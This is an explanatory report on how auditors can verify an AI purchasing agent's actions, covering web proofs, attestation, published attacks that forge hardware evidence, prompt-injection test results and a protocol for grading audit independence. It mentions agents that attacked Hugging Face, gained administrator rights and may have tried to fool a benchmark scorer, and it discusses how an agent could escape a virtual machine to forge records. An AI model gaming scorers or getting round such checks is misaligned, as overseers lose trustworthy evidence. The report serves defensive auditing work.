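Even a full proof shows only that the model computed its reply correctly from a given prompt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model can compute a confident falsehood correctly, and the proof will still pass. The proof also doesn't check whether the prompt is genuine. An employee could fabricate a PDF three days after the disputed payment, send it to the model, and obtain a valid proof of a reply calling for the payment. A re-run would match too, because the model does give that reply to that prompt.

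### Proofs of what a web service sent

If the manufacturer uses a closed model whose provider offers neither proofs nor attestation, it can still prove what the provider's server sent. An ordinary recording of the encrypted connection isn't enough. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so the manufacturer could forge the server's side of the conversation. A web proof prevents this by involving an outside party, called a notary:

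1. The manufacturer's software and the notary open the connection together. Neither can complete it alone, and the server needs no changes.
2. The manufacturer sends its request and reads the reply. The notary helps to run the connection but can't read the contents.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The manufacturer later shows the auditor the relevant parts and hides others, such as its API key. The auditor checks them against the notary's signature.

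*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses web proofs as one part of a system for verifying whole agents. It addresses the risk that whoever runs an agent can impersonate it, and cites developers who did so for financial gain. In this system, an identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. It also specifies how the harness must format requests and read replies. An auditor checks the proof for each part and then checks that the parts are consistent, for example that the account in a payment request is the one in the model's reply.

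VeriTrade is a trading agent built to test this. It gets prices and market sentiment from public services through a TEE proxy, a program in a TEE that relays each request and attests to the exchange. The proxy can read everything it relays, which is acceptable for public data. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the trading decisions, and its replies carry web proofs because the requests contain a secret API key and possibly private instructions. Across 20 runs, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a web proof, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's traffic went through a TEE proxy instead.

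The delay grows during a conversation because each request resends the earlier messages, and the notary has to prepare for more data. These are the average times per message in seconds:

| Model | No proof | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

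Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below threefold, but it reached nearly eightfold for the fastest model by the 32nd message. Their own notaries accepted only 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. A long agent run can easily exceed that limit.

The notary has to be independent, since a manufacturer that controlled it could sign a record of a session that never happened. Grigor and colleagues also assume the web service is honest, so a web proof can't show whether a provider swapped the model.

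The system doesn't stop an operator from withholding results or presenting old proofs as new. A dishonest employee could query the model 20 times and keep only the reply that called for the payment. Grigor and colleagues propose adding cryptographic timestamps. If the notary also numbered the sessions, the auditor could ask about the missing ones.

VET checks the harness mainly through the requests it sends, so it may not reveal that someone removed an internal check on new bank accounts. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses this by combining web-session proofs with a mathematical proof that the harness's code handled each reply correctly. Producing such a proof takes less computation for a harness than for a model because a harness does far less arithmetic. But Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, objects that this design identifies only the program's code, which stays the same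 when an agent gains a new tool during a run.

### How the methods compare with attestation

| | Attestation | Re-running the model | Zero-knowledge proof | Web proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker and the machine's physical host | Whoever re-runs the model | Nobody at the time of the run, but someone must confirm that the commitment is to the approved model | The notary and the web service |
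| What it proves | Which software the machine loaded and what that software signed | The reply is close to what the model would produce | The committed model produced this reply, within the limits of the system | This service sent this reply to this request |
| Cost | A few percent of speed on recent GPUs | One pass through the model for each reply checked | About 41 to 95 times the computing time | About 1.2 to 8 times the delay |
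| Tool effects | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only an online tool's reply, not what it did |
| Closed hosted models | Only if the provider uses a TEE | Only if the provider shares the weights or admits an auditor | Yes, if the provider makes the proof | Yes, without the provider's help |

The manufacturer could adopt web proofs on its own, so they are the most practical choice for a closed model today. Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger evidence about the model, but only the provider can produce them. Re-running takes little enough compute for routine spot checks, and probably suits a provider that wants to find its own faults.

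### Combining the methods with hardware

Zhou argues that an agent's computation must be verifiable for the agent to be trustworthy, but leaves open whether to verify it with hardware attestation, replay or a zero-knowledge proof. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models, Zhou found that consistency between repeated runs varied by a factor of 5.8, so replay would work much better for some models than for others.

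Zhou also gives a formula for how much a series of successful replays rules out. If n randomly chosen replies all pass, the share that would fail is at most

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 300 replies and α at 5%, the limit is about 1%. A manufacturer could pass this test and still have made one false payment in 200, so the auditor would need to replay the disputed step itself.

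Zhou shows that when several agents work in sequence, one unverifiable agent in the middle breaks the verification of everything after it. If an unverified sub-agent read the invoice and passed on the wrong account number, a perfect proof of the payment agent's reply would not reveal the error. Grigor and colleagues reach a similar result for the parts of a single agent. The combined proof withstands only the attackers that every part withstands. A record that uses a different method for each step is therefore only as strong as its weakest step. Applying two methods to the same step is safer because a forger has to defeat both.

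Hardware can fill some of the gaps. A provider could re-run a closed model inside a TEE and release only the result of the comparison, which would keep the weights secret. A notary can also run inside a TEE, which added only 12% to the total time of a 32-message session in Grigor and colleagues' test. Traffic fingerprints like those of Cankaya and colleagues, taken when the messages are sent, could be used to check that a later re-run uses the original prompt and reply.

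For the disputed payment, each competing explanation calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | What could exclude it without a trusted chip | What hardware could add |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | A re-run or zero-knowledge proof of the recorded reply | Attestation of the machine that ran the model |
| Altered harness | A replay of the harness, or a proof of its code | Attestation of the harness at startup |
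| Person using the credentials | A dated web proof of a model reply that called for this payment, with a matching request to the bank | A signing key that only the harness can use |
| PDF invented afterwards | A dated web proof of a request containing the PDF's text | An outside device's record of that day's traffic |
| Planted instruction | Re-runs with the PDF removed | A record of whether the PDF reached the harness |

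Neither a quote nor a proof can replace the experiment in the last row, which re-runs the model with and without the PDF. If the model requests the payment in 90 of 100 runs with the PDF and in none without it, the PDF probably caused the request. If it requests the payment just as often without the PDF, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the company's own instructions. This works even for a closed model, as long as the provider still offers the same version.

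None of these methods would help much if an administrator changed the supplier's bank details by hand, because there would be no model run to repeat and no reply from a web service to verify.

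## How can hardware evidence itself be false?

If an administrator changes a supplier's bank details by hand on the manufacturer's own server, a quote from the server's chip may be the only evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the administrator.

A verifier accepts a quote because it assumes that only a genuine chip can use the key that signed it. Anyone who copies the key can use any computer to sign a quote containing any measurement, and the signature will be valid. Even if the key stays secret, a quote can be false if someone changes the stored measurement before the chip signs it. A genuine quote can also mislead a verifier if it comes from a machine other than the one the verifier means to check. Researchers demonstrated all three attacks between October 2025 and November 2026.

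### Keys from fully updated machines

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. They needed physical access to the server, control of its software, and equipment that a hobbyist could assemble for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose official status was "UpToDate". With these keys, they could sign any TDX or SGX report on any computer, even one that lacked the protection the report described. A verifier that requires the latest updates would still have accepted the forged reports.

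On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. This would still be serious for an audit that uses key binding, because the harness keeps its signing key in that kind of virtual machine.

SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on a protected virtual machine as its trust anchor. After forging that anchor, Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's GPU report as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. They demonstrated this on applications built with software from the hosting company Phala.

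AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update could change how current processors encrypt memory. Battering RAM, a related physical attack, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, and AMD gave the same reply to it in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

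Both companies are consistent about what they promise, but the promise doesn't cover an audited manufacturer that keeps the server in its own building.

### False measurements with genuine signatures

The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, forges a quote without stealing the attestation key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built the device it uses from $159 worth of parts, and someone can install it in minutes. An attacker who controls the server's software can then carry out the rest of the attack without touching the machine again.

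The DDRop attack uses a device that interferes with protected memory under Intel TDX, the server version of Intel SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers gave a virtual machine with a back door the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed that false measurement. This worked even in TDX's stronger, optional memory protection mode. Earlier attacks on up-to-date TDX systems had only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

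Two other attacks forge AMD's reports through software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the first, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents the second, which became public in November. Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and an attached device such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior's researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. They tested one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

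AMD fixes flaws that allow attacks of this kind, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor and BIOS. Its first firmware fix for Mior is dated 12 August, and it planned to send server makers a further update in December. But the fix for Fabricked had not prevented Mior, a separate flaw that also affects the chip's startup. An auditor therefore can't assume that a chip with the latest patch has no remaining flaws.

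Skyfall, an attack that appeared the same week, reads data from AMD's protected virtual machines. *SKYFALL* says that privileged software on the host can carry it out. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, so a harness's signing key might be at risk too.

TPMs have had comparable problems. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, published in August 2026, describes two flaws in code that the Trusted Computing Group supplies to TPM makers. Either could let someone with administrator rights falsify an attestation key, in one case by getting a certificate authority to vouch for it. AMD released most of its corrected firmware between May and August, but server owners have to get it from the server's maker and install it.

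### The root secret of an older AMD chip

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reported a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC 7003 series (codenamed Milan), the first processors with SEV-SNP. The attack extracted the secret from which a chip derives all its attestation keys. It required complete control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware. An attacker with this secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including the newest.

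AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage of the attack a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because that stage depended on the first.

This reply doesn't help an auditor much, because an operator who controls the server can reinstall the old firmware, extract the root secret, and then sign reports that claim the new firmware. A verifier would normally reject reports from outdated versions, but an operator with the root secret can forge the version number as easily as the measurement. The code that runs first on these chips is fixed at manufacture, so AMD can't correct it with an update.

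### What an agent, an intruder and an operator can reach

An agent working inside a virtual machine can't carry out most of these attacks, because it can't attach a device to the memory or replace the host's firmware. A remote intruder who has taken over the host can carry out more of them, and a company that owns the server can, in principle, carry out them all.

| Attack | Agent inside a protected virtual machine | Remote intruder who controls the host | Owner of the server |
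|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | No | No | Yes |
| DDRop | No | Only if somebody has already fitted the device | Yes |
| Fabricked and Mior | No | Possibly, with control of the BIOS as well | Yes |
| Theft of Milan's root secret | No | Possibly, with control of the firmware as well | Yes |
| TPM flaws | Not on the host's TPM | Yes, until the fix is installed | Yes, until the fix is installed |

The software attacks showed that an intruder who controls a host and its firmware might be able to forge hardware evidence remotely. Before them, it was reasonable to assume that forgery required physical access. An agent running in a virtual machine would first have to escape it and take over the host, which is much harder than editing a log. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights on some systems, and such rights might be enough on an ordinary server with an unpatched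 TPM and no protected virtual machine.

The software attacks make less difference to an operator that owns its server, since it could already open the server's case. If the manufacturer rents a virtual machine from a cloud company, it controls neither the hypervisor nor the BIOS, so it is in much the same position as the agent unless it has an accomplice there.

A stolen key works away from the machine it came from, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to attack the server under audit. It could buy a second-hand Milan server, extract its root secret, and sign quotes for a harness running somewhere else. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD chip will accept these quotes. A remote intruder could do the same with a key that somebody else had extracted and sold.

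The insurer can prevent this by recording the identity of the manufacturer's chip when the policy begins and rejecting attestation quotes from any other chip. A forger then has to attack that machine. This check doesn't work with AMD's alternative key, which hides the chip's identity.

### Old records after a leak

A leaked key also casts doubt on quotes signed with it before the leak. Suppose the disputed payment took place on 10 March 2026, and in November an investigator discovers that somebody copied the chip's key. The signature on the March quote is still valid, but a forger could have produced an identical one in November.

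The quote's nonce doesn't prove that the quote was made in March, because a forger in November could include the nonce from March. An auditor also needs evidence that the quote existed by a certain date. The insurer would have that evidence if it had received the quote on the day it was made and kept a copy.

| | Key known to have leaked in June | Date of the leak unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer received the quote on 10 March | The leak doesn't weaken it | Reliable only if the manufacturer probably didn't have the key in March |
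| Manufacturer first produced the quote in November | Worthless without other evidence | Worthless without other evidence |

The right-hand column is more realistic. Researchers publish the date they reported an attack, but nobody knows whether someone else found it earlier. AMD first acknowledged the firmware flaw behind the Milan attack in 2021, so an auditor can't assume that every quote from before May 2026 is safe. Timestamps also don't help if the manufacturer already had the key in March, because it could have sent the insurer a false quote on time.

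Outside witnesses still make backdating harder. If the manufacturer sent each quote's hash to the insurer and to a transparency log, the insurer and the log's operator would both have to cooperate in the fraud. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, similarly recommends that researchers run their calculations in a TEE and that journals archive the resulting proof along with the code.

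Revoking the key's certificate is a blunter response. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, and a verifier that checks it will reject everything signed with a revoked key. This blocks new forgeries, but it also blocks genuine quotes from before the leak, unless the verifier makes an exception for those that a witness received before the leak.

AMD's design makes old records more vulnerable in one respect. Each firmware version has its own secret seed, from which the chip derives its signing key. Each seed is the hash of the next newer one, so anyone who obtains a seed can compute all the older seeds.

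| Firmware version | Seed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37 |
| 3 | 69 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 1 | 21 |

A thief who has the version 2 seed, 61, can square it to get the version 1 seed. With a real hash function instead of squaring, the thief can't work back to the version 3 seed. A leak from old firmware therefore doesn't endanger quotes from newer firmware, which is what a customer who has just installed a security update wants.

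A thief who takes the newest of AMD's seeds can forge quotes for every older version. Schneier and Kelsey's logging keys run in the opposite direction, so past entries stay safe if a key is stolen. An auditor who examines old records needs that protection and, with AMD's seeds, has to get it from outside timestamps.

Attacks such as Mior don't steal the signing key, so there is no compromised key to revoke. The auditor instead has to determine which firmware the machine was running and whether the host could have carried out the attack. Because the key is still secret, the firmware version in the quote is presumably accurate, so the auditor can at least identify quotes made before the fix was installed.

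### Trust in the chip maker

Even with no leak, everyone who relies on a quote also relies on the company that made the chip. According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP has to believe that AMD built no back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, ships security firmware with no exploitable flaws, and runs its certificate service honestly. They describe this as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

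A dishonest chip maker could fake evidence without breaking any security, by certifying a key that belongs to no chip and using it to sign whatever quotes it liked. For the alternative key that some cloud companies use, AMD itself keeps the underlying secrets. There is no evidence that any manufacturer has abused this position, and being caught would destroy a valuable business. A government could still pressure a manufacturer, so rival states are unlikely to accept evidence from each other's chips.

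A hidden change in the silicon would be very hard for an outsider to find. Thompson's warning about microcode applies to the whole security processor. Shen and Qin note that AMD publishes no documentation on how it protects the root secret, so they had to reverse-engineer the protection. They found that some planned safeguards existed in the hardware but were switched off. This looks like an oversight, but an auditor who found it could not easily rule out sabotage. More openness seems to help. After AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, a researcher found several flaws in it, including typographical errors.

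Tampering can also happen between the factory and the server room. Shen and Qin warn that the flaw in Milan's startup code could let a supplier plant malicious firmware on a machine that still starts normally. Some of AMD's Threadripper PRO workstation processors share this flaw and lack the versioned keys that would help a verifier notice. Reinstalling official firmware removes the planted code, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could also fit their device during delivery, and a firmware update wouldn't remove it.

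There are few manufacturers to choose from. Li compares technologies that protect a whole virtual machine and names Intel's and AMD's as the two mature options. Amazon has its own system, while Arm's equivalent was not yet available in commercial clouds in early 2026. NVIDIA's GPU attestation involves another company but does not provide an independent check.

### Custody, location and several vendors

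Using a cloud server keeps the machine out of the suspect's physical reach, but it requires trusting the cloud company's staff. Li prefers cloud servers to local ones because researchers who own their hardware could manipulate it, while a cloud company has a commercial interest in keeping its hardware trustworthy. In the disputed payment, a large cloud company would have little reason to help the manufacturer cheat its supplier. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians and contractors as possible attackers, along with governments that compel access.

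The verifier then needs to know that the machine is in that data centre, and a quote doesn't contain this information. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine while the client believed it had reached the genuine one. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others.

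Chuang and colleagues report that some services responded to TEE.fail by checking that their hardware is in a secure cloud. A stricter option is to accept only listed processors at known sites. In the manufacturer's case, the cloud company could sign a statement that a particular chip is in its building, and the insurer could accept quotes from that chip alone. This protects strongly against a key stolen elsewhere, though the insurer still has to trust the cloud company about where the chip is.

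Using hardware from several vendors can make forgery easier or harder, depending on whether the verifier requires a quote from one vendor or from all of them. Li suggests supporting both Intel and AMD so that a failure at one company doesn't invalidate the whole system. That keeps the system running, but if the verifier accepts a quote from either, a forger can choose the weaker vendor. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of being able to forge each vendor's quotes, independently. If either quote is enough, the operator has a 9.75% chance of being able to cheat. If the verifier requires both, the chance falls to 0.25%.

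Requiring both would be feasible for the purchasing agent. Two copies of the harness, one on each vendor's hardware, could process the same recorded model replies, and the bank could require matching requests from both. The benefit would be smaller than the calculation suggests because the chances are not independent. An owner with the skill and access to attack one server could probably attack the other. Requiring both would help more against a flaw in one company's firmware, such as Mior.

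Newer hardware solves some problems, and a verifier can often confirm the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access. AMD considered the attack out of scope but mitigated it in December 2025. A field in the attestation report shows whether the mitigation is present, so an insurer could refuse reports from machines without it. That field is less reliable on Milan chips because a forger with the root secret can fill it in too, so an insurer would do better to stop accepting Milan altogether.

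Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. The switch alone won't stop physical attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop both defeated TDX.

Parties that can't agree on any chip maker need a different approach. In one design by Cankaya and colleagues, which has not been built, each side checks the other's processor through optical splitters.

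### The skill a forgery takes

Li argues that critics should compare TEEs with what people use now, not with perfection. Faking an attestation takes sophisticated work on hardware, far beyond the ability of a typical academic fraudster, whereas people who check research by hand make mistakes and face social pressure. The comparison favours TEEs even more for agents' logs, because an administrator can rewrite an ordinary log with a text editor in a few minutes, but very few administrators could forge an attestation.

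That gap is narrowing. De Meulemeester and colleagues released their board designs, firmware and attack code, and Shen and Qin published a complete working exploit. Repeating a published attack takes less skill than inventing one, and a company can hire an expert. The parts cost very little compared with a payment of 48,000 euros.

But hiring an expert creates a witness, and a device in a server is physical evidence of fraud. For a dispute of this size, the risk of getting caught would probably deter most companies, and a dishonest employee acting alone would rarely have the means. A state trying to hide a large AI project would have the experts and the money, and would control the building.

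## What does a genuine hardware record leave unproved?

Few companies could forge hardware evidence, so in a dispute over 48,000 euros the attestation quote is probably genuine. If it is, and the manufacturer also kept signed tool calls and a hash of every document and sent the insurer hourly reports, the auditor can be confident that the approved harness received the PDF and requested the payment. Whether the insurer should pay the claim still depends partly on questions that can't be answered from the hardware record.

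### Planted instructions

An agent that follows a planted instruction is still running the correct software. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a TEE guarantees the integrity of the code but not of the intent behind an action, so it will still run an agent that an attacker has taken over. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit. It could correctly show that an agent had permission to read a database, even if the agent then stole data from it.

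*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured the difference by running 14 kinds of attack on simulated organisations and adding its security checks one at a time. Most attacks had 75 trials, spread over five models and five wordings, and a panel of AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped. These are the results for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Stopped without the attestation check | Stopped with it |
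|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone plants an instruction in the data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The 52% came from the models' own refusals, and the rate varied from 0% on two models to 93% on another. The test used no chip, and its attestation check only compared values inside one program. It also used older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may resist better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. A more resistant model makes a successful attack less likely, but if one does succeed, the quote will look the same as it would without the attack.

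Another approach is to look for the effects of an attack. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials and so passes every identity check. Its system, AEGIS, monitors what an agent does on a scientific computing cluster and compares this with a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and other resources that the agent's task requires. Checking against this profile alone caught 75% of the attacks in one test, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

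AEGIS assumes that whoever defends the cluster also administers it, so it is better suited to helping an honest operator than to auditing a dishonest one. It also detects a hijacked agent only if the agent does something outside its profile. The disputed payment would have fitted such a profile unless it included a rule about new bank accounts.

### The quality of the rules

A hardware record can show which rules were in force, but not whether they worked well. Jin and colleagues had a TEE sign a quote for each of an agent's replies, and measured how well their guardrails worked. The guardrail for harmful content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A quote would still have been valid for any unsafe example the guardrail missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise such a quote as proof of safety.

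Their design requires the guardrail's code to be public so that anyone can check its hash, but this also lets a dishonest developer study the code to look for harmful replies that it lets through. If the code is kept secret, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, attestation alone can't show that it has any particular safety property, so a trusted auditor would first have to inspect it.

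A guardrail's rules may be good but not running. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. It notes that attesting to the package alone would not have revealed this, so an auditor also needs a record of the rules the software actually loaded.

Suppose the manufacturer's harness accepted a new bank account whenever the email announcing it appeared to come from the supplier's address. A genuine record could show that the harness applied this rule correctly on the day of the payment, but not whether the rule was careless. To assess that, the insurer could compare the rule with what similar companies do. Siddique concedes that TRACE records have the same limit.

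### Why the model acted

Otsuka and colleagues describe two techniques that come closer to showing an agent's reasons. One attaches a contract to the agent's identity. The contract lists what the agent must and must not do, and software enforces it while the agent runs. But an agent could follow every term while pursuing a goal its operator never intended. The other turns a model's internal numerical values into a signal that can help show which model produced a reply, but not whether an attacker had corrupted the model's reasoning.

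Signing the model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it was the real reason for the action. Some designs don't record the reasoning at all. For example, the log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* doesn't capture the prompt, the model's reasoning or its output.

For the disputed payment, the auditor probably doesn't need to know the model's reasons. Running the model many times with and without the PDF can show whether the PDF caused the payment request, which is what matters to the insurer. Motive matters more when the agent is under suspicion. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about whether the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions or a way to fool its scorer. Perfect hardware records of the same events would still have allowed both interpretations.

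None of the mechanisms that Otsuka and colleagues survey proves intent. They leave open whether cryptography ever could, and they suggest that assessing intent may require human oversight.

### Who authorised the payment

Current systems can record one step of delegation fairly well. Otsuka and colleagues describe an access token that names both the user and the agent acting for that user. They also describe a system that asks the user for approval on a separate device.

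If an agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action. Each agent should pass on narrower permissions than it received, such as permission to pay one invoice rather than any known supplier. But services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they can't automatically detect when an agent has widened them. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations said they had full visibility into communications between their agents.

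Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that no single decision approved. One of the manufacturer's managers might have allowed the agent to update supplier records from emails, and another might have allowed it to pay any account in those records. Together, these permissions would let a stranger redirect a payment by email, though neither manager intended that.

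*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* includes a similar case, in which one request gathers private data from two offices to build a combined profile of a person. An honest task can look exactly the same, so the system can't block the request without also blocking legitimate work. Instead, it flags the request in its log for human review.

The manufacturer could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring a named employee to sign the exact account number and amount on a separate device. The harness would log the signature before paying. The signature would be good evidence that the employee's device approved this particular payment, but the PDF might have deceived the employee too.

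### Actions outside the record

An authentic record can also omit important events. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* records the actions the system allowed, but not those it refused. The system's attestation check runs only when a request first enters the simulated group of organisations, so it doesn't check agents that receive the task later.

Some agents may leave no record. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Otsuka and colleagues say strict rules can increase the number of unmonitored agents, because employees whose agents lack company credentials may move them to places the company doesn't log. If an employee of the manufacturer ran a second agent on a laptop, with a copy of the bank's API key, the approved agent's record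 would contain nothing about the second agent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's authenticity, which depends on who could have altered it, from its coverage, which depends on how much of what happened it describes. They illustrate the difference with figures from Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company. Certisyn observed 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and stored a hash of what it received.

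It had to exclude 82 of the addresses because its readings may have been partial. For 74 of these, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would accept. The other eight were compressed files cut off at the same limit. A chip could sign a correct hash of a truncated page, but that hash is evidence only about the part that arrived. Similarly, a harness that hashed only the first part of a long attachment could miss a planted instruction on a later page.

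The second figure shows what a check can miss when it measures the wrong property. Certisyn found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations, and 294 of them still had the same number of bytes. A monitor that compared only file sizes would have missed almost 99% of the changes. Changing the last digits of a bank account number from 52 to 61 would also leave a file's size the same.

These figures come from a company measuring its own system, and they are about web pages, so they don't indicate how often agents' records are incomplete. They do show that better signatures would not have solved either problem.

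Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Certisyn's proposal that each important record should state whether the observation finished, what set of items it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The statement could still be false or mistaken, so the auditor should compare it with an independent count where one exists. For example, if the bank statement lists 412 payments for March and the agent's signed log contains 409, the log covers 99.3% of the payments, and three need an explanation.

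### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main proposal, first published in September 2026, is a protocol that grades how independent an audit is. It has three axes: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. Each axis has four grades:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
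|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
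| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and an independent route to the data | Records made in attested execution or with a proof of the model's computation |

The evidence grades depend on who could tamper with a record unnoticed. The agent can do so at grade 0 but not at grade 1, where the operator or the provider still can. Grade 2 exposes anyone who rewrites a record after it enters the log, and grade 3 also exposes a record that someone fabricated before it was logged. No grade protects against a compromised attestation key.

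An audit has seven steps:

1. The auditor lists the agents, their tools and their credentials, including any agents that help with the audit.
2. The auditor records who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, which gives the first grade.
3. The auditor compares the models, tools and safeguards that each side actually runs. This gives the second grade, which can't exceed 1 if either side withholds the information.
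4. The auditor grades every record on which the conclusion will rest, and notes what it covers. The lowest of these grades becomes the evidence grade.
5. The auditor tests the agent with attacks such as planted instructions.
6. A named person, never an AI system, decides on the audit's conclusion.
7. The report gives all three grades and the share of important records whose coverage is stated. If anyone has measured how often the auditor misses faults and raises false alarms, it gives both rates.

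The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for this rule because a cheat needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor controlled by the manufacturer can sign any conclusion, and altered evidence can support any story. If the auditor uses the same model as the agent, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other.

Suppose the insurer appoints the auditor, who uses simple rule-based checks instead of an AI model and has attested records from the harness. All three grades could then be 3. But if the conclusion also depends on the database's log of the change to the supplier's bank details, the evidence grade and the overall grade both fall to 1, because the manufacturer's administrator can edit that log.

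### Numbers from a model

Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model of an audit of a purchasing agent much like the manufacturer's. The model calculates the chance that an audit will both find and report a fault that the agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's input values rather than measuring them in real audits. The table lists the grades in the order control, components, evidence.

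| Audit | Grades | Planted instruction | Duplicate invoice with a new payee | Log rewritten by the operator | Secret coordination between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
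| External firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5.9% comes from three assumptions: the agent and the auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults, 90% of these misses come from weaknesses they share when they use the same model family, and an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Out of 1,000 planted instructions, the agent misses 100. The auditor's AI also misses the 90 that exploit a shared weakness, but catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. The team reports 60% of those, or 5.9 of the 100 the agent missed.

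An external firm using the same model family finds just as few. Assuming it reports 90% of what it finds, the share reported is 8.9%. Hiring an outsider therefore helps little if the outsider's AI misses the same things.

In the model, the improvement to 77.3% for the external audit with attested records comes entirely from the different components. The figure for planted instructions is the same when a signed and witnessed log replaces the attested records, so it is not evidence for hardware.

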